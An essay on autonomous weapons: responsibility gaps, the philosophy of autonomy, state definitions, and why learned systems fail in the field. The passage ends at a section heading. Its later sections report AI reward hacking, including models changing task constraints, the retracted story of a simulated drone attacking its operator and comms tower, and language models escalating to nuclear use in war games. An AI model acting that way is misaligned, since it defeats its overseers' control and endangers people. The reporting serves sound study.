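A homing missile can pursue a target without consciousness, a will or malice. Many such missiles steer by a rule called proportional navigation. The seeker measures how fast the line of sight to the target is rotating, and the missile turns at a fixed multiple of that rate, typically three to five times. If the line of sight stops rotating while the distance shrinks, the missile and the target are on a collision course. The missile follows a swerving aircraft by repeating this calculation, though the pilot may feel hunted.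 If the pilot drops a flare, a simple heat-seeker may chase that instead, because its designers could only make it seek a hot spot, not an enemy aircraft. It would pursue a friendly aircraft for the same reason.

A chess program is far more competent than the missile but no more malicious. It assigns scores to positions, searches through possible moves and replies, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. If a programmer reversed the sign of the score, the same program would search just as deeply for ways to lose. But competence alone is not dangerous. The rules of chess fully specify the program's objective, and the program can only move pieces. The missile is dangerous because it carries a warhead and its objective leaves out nearly everything that matters to the people nearby.

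Russell's warnings about weapons rest on a different argument, which is about scale. In remarks quoted on the blog Ethical Psychology, he said that someone could put a million small anti-personnel weapons in a single truck, open the back and wipe out a city. He told the NZ Herald that autonomous weapons are "much more dangerous than nuclear weapons", having first made the newspaper agree not to illustrate the interview with a Terminator. *Slaughterbots*, a short film he released in 2017 with the Future of Life Institute, shows palm-sized drones with explosive charges hunting down student protesters and members of Congress.

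In that scenario the weapons do exactly what their owner intends, so the harm does not come from a badly stated objective. The malicious one is the person who opens the truck, and autonomy matters because that person no longer needs a million pilots. The comparison with nuclear weapons is hard to assess because nobody has fielded such a force, but it does not depend on the drones having minds.

### Autonomy as self-government

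Philosophers usually mean something else by autonomy. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and the Greeks applied it to cities that made their own laws. Immanuel Kant applied it to the will in 1785. He held that a will is autonomous when it follows a law that it gives itself through reason, rather than one set by anything else, including the person's own appetites.

Later writers kept the idea of self-government but tied it less closely to a universal moral law. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people, unlike other animals, have wants about which of their wants should move them. An addict may crave a drug and also wish not to act on the craving. If the addict goes out to buy the drug, an engineer would call the trip autonomous because nobody is directing it. Frankfurt would say that the addict's will is not free, because the addict is acting on a desire they reject.

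The radar-hunting munition has no autonomy of this kind, because people supplied its objective and it cannot endorse or reject that objective. Some researchers think future machines will need something closer to this kind of autonomy. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines must make their own moral judgements to be both generally intelligent and good.

The two meanings are easy to confuse. Waser (2013) distinguishes "operational" autonomy, which a tool can have, from "volitional" autonomy, which belongs to entities with intentions or goals. He complains that both the Pentagon's directive and Human Rights Watch's campaign report *Losing Humanity* lack this distinction. Without it, someone can argue that a drone is autonomous, that autonomous agents are responsible for their own acts, and that the drone's owner is therefore not responsible for the strike. The conclusion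 does not follow, because the first premise is true of operational autonomy and the second of volitional autonomy. The opposite mistake is to argue that real autonomy requires a will and no machine has one, so there are no autonomous weapons to regulate.

Ordinary descriptions of machines encourage the confusion. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, defines autonomy as a system using AI to determine its course of action "by making its own decisions", according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. In 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines with "the power and the discretion to take human lives" morally repugnant, in a speech quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban*. A weapon has discretion in the limited sense that its software determines whether a condition holds, but in everyday speech the word suggests that someone thought about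 what to do.

### Who is to blame if the choice is the machine's own?

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) examines what would follow if a weapon were autonomous in the strong sense. Sparrow imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knows the situation and has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the killing would frighten other troops. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one when the machine does it.

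Sparrow begins with the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. An army that ignores this condition treats its enemies like vermin. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and nobody could prosecute war crimes without identifying a culprit. Sparrow then makes a claim about autonomy, that nobody else is responsible for an agent's acts to the extent that they stem from the agent's own ends.

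The programmers are the first people to consider blaming, and they deserve blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, the buyers accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

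The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility, since an officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison if autonomy means only unpredictability. But armies want these weapons because they expect them to choose targets well. If the machine really chooses, the officer's orders influence but do not determine what it does, and punishing the officer for the result becomes unfair.

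The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold an agent responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. A robot would have to suffer in a way that would make people feel they had seriously wronged it if they later found it innocent. Frustrating its goals or cutting off its power would not be enough. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines to spare soldiers' lives.

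Sparrow compares the machines that fall in between to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody is held responsible, or to the officer who is blamed. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem, but Sparrow expects this to work only for a time, because the speed of combat and the vulnerability of radio links will push armies towards removing that person.

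The weakest step is the claim that an agent's autonomy frees everyone else from responsibility. Someone who hires a killer shares the blame for the murder even though the killer chose freely. Military subordinates are as autonomous as anyone else, yet international law holds commanders criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if the commanders knew or should have known about them and failed to act. A commander who launched Sparrow's aircraft with good reason to suspect that it might kill prisoners would be in a similar position. A gap in responsibility would remain only if the commander had taken every reasonable care.

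Andreas Matthias had already described such a gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004), without supposing that machines have goals of their own. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. An operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by stating what the machine will do. Even a candle comes with an unwritten manual. Someone who uses it normally and burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

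Matthias argues that no such manual can exist for a machine that keeps learning while in use. In one of the paper's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. By then the system has changed its own parameters, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. Such errors are unavoidable because the system learns by trial and error. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator had enough control to be blamed fairly.

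This version is more relevant to real weapons because it requires only learning and unpredictability. It applies best to systems that keep learning after delivery, and less well to those whose makers freeze the parameters beforehand. Matthias also says that we cannot use statistics about how often a machine performs well to decide who is responsible. That seems too strict, since artillery tables are also statistical and gunners are still responsible for where they fire. Matthias does accept that a manufacturer could be at fault for selling adaptive lifts without warning of the dangers. The equivalent for a weapon is the decision to field or launch it, for which people can be judged.

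Sparrow agrees that people remain responsible for present weapons. The existing systems in his 2007 paper include the BAT, an American munition that homes in on tanks by their sound and that one source called "a fully autonomous weapons system". But he concludes that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray, so his argument does not excuse the commanders who use them today. The draft UN text also recognises that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, a point Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V*, its March 2026 statement to the Geneva talks.

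States still disagree about whether existing law is sufficient. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that some, including Russia and the United States, think it is, while others want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps. The law's obligations fall on states and individuals, so a machine's involvement does not remove them, though it may make it harder to prove which person was at fault.

Philosophers have also proposed ways to assign responsibility for the more autonomous machines that Sparrow had in mind. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. Consent makes this less unfair to that person, who still has no control over the act. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that our existing moral understanding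 of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. Others have tried to close the responsibility gap by redefining control to require that a system respond to human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person.

### Killing without moral reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser objected to autonomous weapons in 2015 on almost the opposite ground, that a machine cannot make moral choices at all. They wanted an objection that better technology could not remove. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post on the philosopher John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out their first argument in three steps. A machine could exercise moral judgement only if people could reduce that judgement to a complete list of principles. People cannot do this, because however subtle the rules are, applying them mechanically will seem wrong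 in some cases. Machines therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

Danaher doubts both premises. Philosophers have not settled whether moral judgement can be codified, and a programmer need not write out the principles if a machine can infer them from many sample cases. The second doubt has grown stronger since 2015, because language models now give plausible answers to moral questions without being given a list of principles, though this does not prove that they judge anything.

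The second argument in the 2015 paper avoids this difficulty. Purves and colleagues argue that even a machine that always did what the best soldier would have done would not be acting for the right reasons, because it would have no moral reasons at all. They compare deploying it to sending a sociopath to war. They think we should be uneasy about leaving life-and-death decisions to someone who is not moved by moral reasons, even if that person never broke a rule.

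Danaher tests this with invented error rates. A human soldier with sound moral judgement attacks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, because of slowness and poor information, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 percent of the time. Choosing the soldier would mean 15 more wrongful attacks in every hundred, and the people harmed might reasonably ask what they gained from the soldier's better motives. Purves and colleagues partly agree, saying that the lack of moral reasons counts strongly against using the weapon but that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh it. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) points out that real soldiers sometimes act from hatred or revenge, and argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason may be preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one.

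Many sceptics believe that acting for a moral reason requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the agent, as there is something it is like to feel pain. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that it does not, and that moral agency needs four capacities: intentional action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. People exercise some of these without any accompanying experience. For example, a traveller who takes a passport to Zurich acts on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but the belief does not feel like anything. Semler's claim is about what is possible in principle and does not imply that any existing weapon has the four capacities.

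Sparrow's argument is also hard to combine with this one, because it assumes a machine whose choices are truly its own, while Purves and colleagues say that a machine cannot make moral choices. If they are right, the natural response is to treat the weapon as an instrument and blame the people who used it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both arguments and concludes that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

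The argument from human dignity applies no matter who is to blame or how often the weapon errs. A soldier who may lawfully shoot a frightened conscript can decide not to. An autonomous weapon has only a target profile, which contains nothing about mercy or the value of a life. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) moved from responsibility to respect, arguing that using autonomous weapons fails to express respect for enemy combatants or even expresses disrespect. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the supposed difference between autonomous and widely accepted weapons illusory. An artillery shell cannot show respect either, and the crew firing it may never see the people it kills.

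Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine is worse than being killed by a person. They argue that soldiers tacitly agree to give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth. An army that sends a machine instead breaks this agreement. One may reply that the soldiers who launch the machine are party to the agreement, just as gunners are.

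The dignity argument applies most strongly to weapons that select people, and not at all to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. It also applies to land mines, which have no AI. Sparrow accepted this in 2007, writing that anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed.

### The British and Chinese definitions

Britain's Ministry of Defence once defined autonomous weapons as machines with "the ability to understand higher-level intent" that could decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to Parliament, Watts quotes this definition along with the criticisms that it set a very high and possibly unattainable technical bar and that it differed from the definitions many other states used.

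The ministry contrasted such systems with automated ones, which follow programmed rules. Neither a ship's gun nor a Harpy understands what its commander is trying to achieve, so both counted as automated under this definition. Britain had meanwhile promised not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* argued that the "narrow and futuristic" definition undermined that promise. A government could keep the promise while building weapons that chose and attacked targets without anyone's approval.

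Pressure from campaigners and from a House of Lords committee on AI had some effect. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) found signs of flexibility in a ministry paper that year, and the ministry later withdrew the doctrine that contained the definition. The government dropped the language about intent in a 2022 policy paper. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, the government now considers it unacceptable for systems to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording can apply to existing weapons because it concerns what people do rather than what the machine understands, though how much it requires depends on what counts as appropriate.

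China set an even narrower test in 2018, with five criteria that Lawfare quotes. An autonomous weapon had to be lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout its task, and be impossible to stop once started. It also had to kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and to learn from its environment so that its capabilities grew beyond human expectations. At the Geneva talks that April, China said it wanted a treaty banning only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) noted that China's air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day.

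A weapon must meet all five criteria, so failing any one excludes it. A ship's gun is excluded because its crew can switch it off. Even an old anti-personnel mine is excluded because it does not learn, although it is lethal, unsupervised, impossible to recall and triggered by anyone who steps on it. Few armies would want a weapon that met all five criteria, since they could not stop it or choose whom it attacked. The law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban limited to this class would add very little.

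China has since repurposed the list. In a working paper for the UN talks, China (2022) used the five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states should consider prohibiting. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. States would choose their own measures to regulate these. Some weapons fit neither category. For example, a munition that attacks only radars, never learns and cannot be recalled after launch does not meet the paper's description of an acceptable weapon, but it also lacks some of the five characteristics of an unacceptable one.

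China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in October 2025 that it supports negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", after states have agreed on the characteristics of the weapons and the scope of the rules. China's *Working paper* (2025), dated that November, backs the Geneva talks and offers no definition. China did not block the expert group's September 2026 report, which characterizes autonomous weapons without requiring them to learn or to be impossible to stop.

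## Why do learned systems act in ways their makers did not foresee?

Learned systems surprise their makers because engineers choose only the training examples or the reward, and a training procedure then finds parameters that score well. Many different patterns can produce the same high score. A system trained on pictures of tanks in snow and lorries on grass could score perfectly by distinguishing white from green, and nobody would notice until it labelled a lorry in snow as a tank. Such a system can be reliable in the conditions where its makers tested it even though they cannot predict what it will do elsewhere.

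### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained and tested a system and those in which people use it. It matters because an error rate is an average, and the average depends on what the system meets. Let x be an input such as a radar image, y its correct label and f(x) the label the system gives. Let L be 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

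training error = average of L(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) drawn from P_train

error in use = average of L(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) drawn from P_use

The distributions P_train and P_use describe how often each kind of image occurs in the training collection and in the field, respectively. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1 percent of vehicles in open country and 40 percent in towns. If 95 percent of the training images come from open country, its training error is about 3 percent. If an army then uses it where 80 percent of the vehicles are in towns, its error rises to about 32 percent, although the classifier has not changed. Engineers normally hold back some images for a final test, but if these come from the same collection, the test estimates the error under P_train rather than P_use.

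A learned system's accuracy can fall sharply in scenes unlike those it was trained on. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a neural network to name forty types of civilian vehicle in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. The training images came from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network correctly named 96.8 percent of the vehicles in images from those scenes that it had not been trained on. In images from a factory, an urban area and woodland, its accuracy was 22.8 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing.

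Shaya also varied the angle at which the radar looked down, keeping the number of training images fixed. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

In a further test, thirty of the forty types had training images at the test angle and ten did not. Across a 45-degree gap, the network correctly named only 9.0 percent of the images of those ten types, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had training images at that angle. It mislabeled 89.5 percent of them as one of the other thirty types. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to associate the way vehicles look from that angle with the types it had seen from there. It did much better on those thirty types, so a user could have thought it worked well at that angle.

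These results come from public research data and mostly from one network, not from a fielded weapon. But the US Air Force had a similar problem in 2021. Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* that an experimental target-recognition program performed well in perfect conditions and badly after a subtle change. It was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 percent. The Air Force Times later quoted Major General Daniel Simpson as saying, "It was confidently wrong." A confidence score comes from the same parameters as the label, so it can stay high when the images stop resembling the training data.

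### Accidental features of the training data

A system can also score well by using features that happen to appear alongside the target. MSTAR, the standard test for radar recognition, contains images of ten types of military vehicle, and modern networks score about 99 percent on it. Shaya erased the central part of every image, including the vehicle, leaving only a frame of background 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Researchers had warned of this flaw in MSTAR as early as 2004. Details of how its makers collected the images are not public, so outsiders cannot say exactly why the background identifies the vehicle.

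The newer collection with forty vehicle types has the same flaw. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on backgrounds alone and on vehicles alone, then tested each on familiar and new scenes.

| What the network saw | Accuracy on training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The background caused the network to make errors in new scenes, and hiding it raised accuracy by eight points. But a network given only the vehicles still lost more than 60 points of accuracy when the scene changed, so reliance on the background explains only a small part of the drop.

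Shaya found that SARATR-X, a larger model first trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background more than the ordinary network did, although a larger model trained on more data might be expected to learn what vehicles look like. With the vehicles erased, SARATR-X was four to six points more accurate than the ordinary network. The two were about equally accurate on whole images, so the usual benchmark score would not have revealed this difference.

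### When targets are rare

The proportion of targets in a system's input can also shift. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass a sensor and 10 of them are tanks. A classifier finds 99 percent of the tanks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles, so it flags about 10 tanks and about 10 of the 990 other vehicles. Half of the vehicles it flags are not tanks, even though it labels 99 percent of all vehicles correctly.

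If the false-alarm rate rises to 3 percent, the classifier flags about 30 other vehicles along with the 10 tanks, and only a quarter of those flagged are tanks. In general,

share of flagged vehicles that are tanks = dp / (dp + a(1 − p))

where p is the proportion of tanks in the traffic, d the share of tanks that the classifier finds and a its false-alarm rate. When p is small, the result depends mostly on how a compares with p. With one tank per 1,000 vehicles instead of ten, even the better classifier would be right about only one flagged vehicle in eleven. A manufacturer that tested it on equal numbers of tanks and lorries would have found 99 percent of the flags correct.

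*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news classifier, found this effect in real data. The classifier still ranked articles fairly well on topics absent from its training data, though a measure of ranking quality fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. But the fixed cut-off above which it flagged an article became unusable, partly because the kind of article it was meant to flag was rarer among the new topics. Setting a new cut-off would have required labelled articles on those topics, which a real user would not have had.

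### Inputs altered to deceive

An opponent can search for inputs that a learned system gets wrong. In 2013 researchers found that they could change the label an image classifier gave by altering a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. Armies have long used decoys and camouflage against human observers, but alterations aimed at software may look ordinary to a person. Every copy of a classifier also has the same parameters, so an alteration that causes an error in one copy will generally cause the same error in the others.

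*HARVE* (2026) measured a similar weakness in eight reward models, which are learned systems that score the answers of other AI systems. The researchers paired good answers with ones altered to earn undeservedly high scores. Depending on the model, the good answer scored higher in 68 to 84 percent of the pairs on average. On one kind of alteration, which involved removing hedges from an answer, one model preferred the good answer only 21 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of alteration. These models score text, so the percentages do not apply to radars or cameras, but the errors here and with the altered pictures both occur because the learned pattern only approximates what its makers wanted.

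### Objectives satisfied in unintended ways

Developers use reward models to train other systems. During training, a system can learn to raise its score by exploiting something the scoring omits, without improving the intended result. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without a human opponent looking for flaws. For example, if engineers trained a munition in simulation and rewarded it whenever an enemy radar stopped transmitting, it might learn to fly conspicuously so that crews switched off their radars, and never strike anything. This is a small-scale case of Russell's problem of the badly stated objective.

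Most of the recent evidence comes from language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave such models tasks that they could complete honestly or by exploiting a loophole. The rate of exploitation ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models tried to change a task's constraints in order to succeed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that DeepSeek-V3, which developers trained further with rewards to make R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6 percent. The survey treats this difference as suggestive evidence about one family of models and warns against pooling rates from different tests.

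A model that behaves well in one test may still behave badly in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text-based games and found that how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict how often it cheated in another.

The best-known military example of reward hacking never happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a simulated drone rewarded for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. In his account, the drone "killed" its operator when told to hold fire. After it was trained not to do that, it attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets and social media users spread the story as a real test. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that Hamilton admitted he had misspoken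 and said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force said it had conducted no such simulation.

Hamilton added that one could see the outcome was plausible without running the experiment. The reasoning is coherent because a reward that counts only destroyed missile sites gives no value to obeying an order to stop. But the story is not evidence that any drone, real or simulated, has behaved this way.

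### Goals that generalise wrongly

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, software learned to play a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the software could not learn from the reward which of the two was the goal.

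According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), a system learns the wrong goal only if its training conditions are too uniform or if some proxy matches the intended goal in training but not in use. For example, a munition trained in a simulator where enemy launchers always stand at the ends of tracks could learn to search for the ends of tracks instead of launchers.

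Here the system stays skilful, whereas ordinary distribution shift often makes a system clumsy, and that skill can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that a better model of how the world works would normally help a system in new conditions, but that a system with the wrong goal may then pursue it more effectively. For example, better navigation would bring the munition to the wrong place more often. The demonstrations so far are mostly in games and simulations, so they show that the failure is possible, but not how common it would be in weapons.

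### Systems that react to one another

Two systems can produce a result that neither would produce alone. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed a textbook on flies for sale on Amazon for more than a million dollars. Two booksellers were using simple pricing programs that involved no learning. The first program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, to be slightly cheaper, and the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27, so ten rounds multiplied them by about eleven. The price passed 23 million dollars before anyone stepped in. Testing either program against a fixed price would have revealed no fault.

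Opposing weapons or military advisory systems could also react to each other faster than people could follow. The best available evidence comes from simulations with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had thirty options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither player saw the other's choice until both had committed.

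In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and in 76 percent the escalation reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Two of these resulted from a rule that randomly made some actions more extreme, to imitate accidents, and in the third Gemini chose it. No model selected any of the eight options for making a concession.

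The outcome depended heavily on which models played each other. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat in a 16-turn game. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

GPT-5.2 also behaved differently when a game had a deadline. Payne's escalation ladder puts nuclear signalling at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450 and all-out war at 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with deadlines. An evaluator who had run only open-ended games would have called it restrained. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

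### How much the nuclear simulations prove

Payne's rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action on a turn generally gained territory, a large enough lead ended the game, and in some scenarios a player was told that the opportunity might not come again. One of the two leaders the models played had a profile describing a high tolerance for risk. Payne replies that models differed under identical rules and profiles, and kept their distinctive styles when they changed sides. This supports the finding that models differ from one another, but does not show that they would escalate so often in a game with other rules. Payne also grants that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

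League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a different game, in which AI players in a border crisis set their own aims and described their own moves. The players found ways out of the crisis in the first version, and also in a second that gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, which gave that side an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had blamed escalation on the models' training text, which they think contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson suspect the game's objectives instead, but they ran each version only a few times and say these runs cannot settle the question.

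A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. The contrast with Payne's 95 percent is smaller than it looks because Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 separate choices each. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it.

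Models in the benchmark also often gave inconsistent answers. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers matched for just 43 percent of the escalation prompts. In 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in policy. The study had no human answers for comparison, the models were not controlling weapons, and a single multiple-choice question is much simpler than a real consultation. The simulations do show that small changes in the setting can greatly change a model's advice, and that one run is not enough to describe its behaviour.

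### Learning that continues after deployment

A system that keeps learning in use can come to behave differently from the version its makers tested, as Matthias's adaptive lift did. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) examined versions of language models saved during training. Some versions exploited loopholes less than 5 percent of the time but scored highly on a separate probe for early signs of reward hacking. After further training, their exploitation rate averaged 37 percent. Versions that already exploited loopholes 15 to 30 percent of the time, but scored low on the probe, reached only 25 percent. A tester who looked only at current behaviour would have approved the versions that later became worse.

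The training took place in a laboratory, but a fielded weapon that learned from rewards would go through the same kind of process with less supervision. Most makers can avoid the problem by freezing the parameters before delivery. But a later software update creates a new version, and the old test results no longer fully apply to it.

### What a test can establish

Suppose engineers run 300 independent trials of a weapon and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)^300, which is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. They cannot say with the same confidence that it is zero, or even below one in a thousand. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

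The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the engineers fly past the same three vehicles a hundred times on one dry afternoon, they learn very little about other vehicles. The calculation also applies only to the conditions they sampled. Shaya's network would have scored above 95 percent accuracy in a test of any length on sandstone and bare soil, but no such test would have revealed what happened in a town.

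Simulations make it easier for engineers to sample more conditions, but somebody has to think of each condition first. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that war games using language models are useful as stress tests because they can expose failures, but that they do not by themselves show that a system is safe for real decisions. Inspecting how a system reaches its outputs could in principle provide some of the missing evidence, but learned systems are hard to interpret.

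### Older weapons and soldiers also surprise people

Defenders of learned systems can reply that no weapon is perfectly predictable. In February 1991 an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's hand-written software counted time in tenths of a second and stored one tenth as a slightly inaccurate binary number. After about 100 hours of continuous running, the error had grown to a third of a second, so the system looked for the missile more than half a kilometre from its true position. The designers had expected crews to run it for much shorter periods, so this system too failed under conditions nobody had tested. Soldiers can be even harder to predict, because they get tired, frightened and angry.

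The comparison is fair, but a learned classifier's errors may be harder to correct and can recur on a larger scale. Engineers traced the Patriot's fault to one calculation and corrected it. A learned classifier that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher has no single faulty line of code, and retraining it on more buses may change how it classifies other objects. Every copy of the classifier will also make the same mistake when given the same image, while soldiers' mistakes vary, so an error that one soldier might make at one checkpoint could occur at a thousand places on the same day.

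Another part of the reply is that practical remedies exist, and some have measurable effects. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested systems that find land mines in photographs. All of them lost accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, but the best system's score fell only from 0.880 to 0.799 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect, a far smaller loss than that of Shaya's network. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues improved vehicle detection in new places by 4 to 23 percent over a detector trained only on the original images. Their method needs some imagery from the new place, which an army may not have before it arrives.

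Cropsey, an Air Force officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, said that with narrow uses, operators still have a "fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like and can check them. Operators may still miss errors. Software can also do some of the checking. Shaya proposes comparing the angle of each radar image with the training angles for each type of vehicle, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) studies programs that monitor a system in use and raise an alarm when its inputs stop resembling the training data. A rule like Shaya's works only for differences that somebody thought to measure, and a monitor may take time to detect a change.

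Freezing a system's parameters only stops it from learning further. The system can still rely on the background of an image, pursue the wrong goal, or make mistakes in a town that was not in its training data.

The reply largely succeeds for a ship's gun that fires only at fast objects over open sea, because the task is narrow, the software can stay fixed, and engineers can sample most of the conditions it will meet. It is much weaker for a weapon that searches for vehicles among civilian traffic, where scenes vary widely and targets are rare. Once the enemy learns what the weapon responds to, it also has a reason to move vehicles into towns, cover them or alter their appearance. Each change, made when the enemy chooses, moves conditions away from those the engineers tested.

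## Can anyone tell why a learned system chose a target?

Nobody can yet explain, fully and reliably, why a large learned system gave a particular output. Engineers can record every number in the calculation and repeat it exactly, but this record does not show whether the system chose a target because, for example, it had a launch rail and was travelling with a convoy. Researchers call this difficulty opacity. It matters for safety because someone who knew what a system had learned to respond to could foresee some errors that tests miss. Several methods give partial explanations, though some of the most popular have failed simple checks.

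### Where opacity comes from

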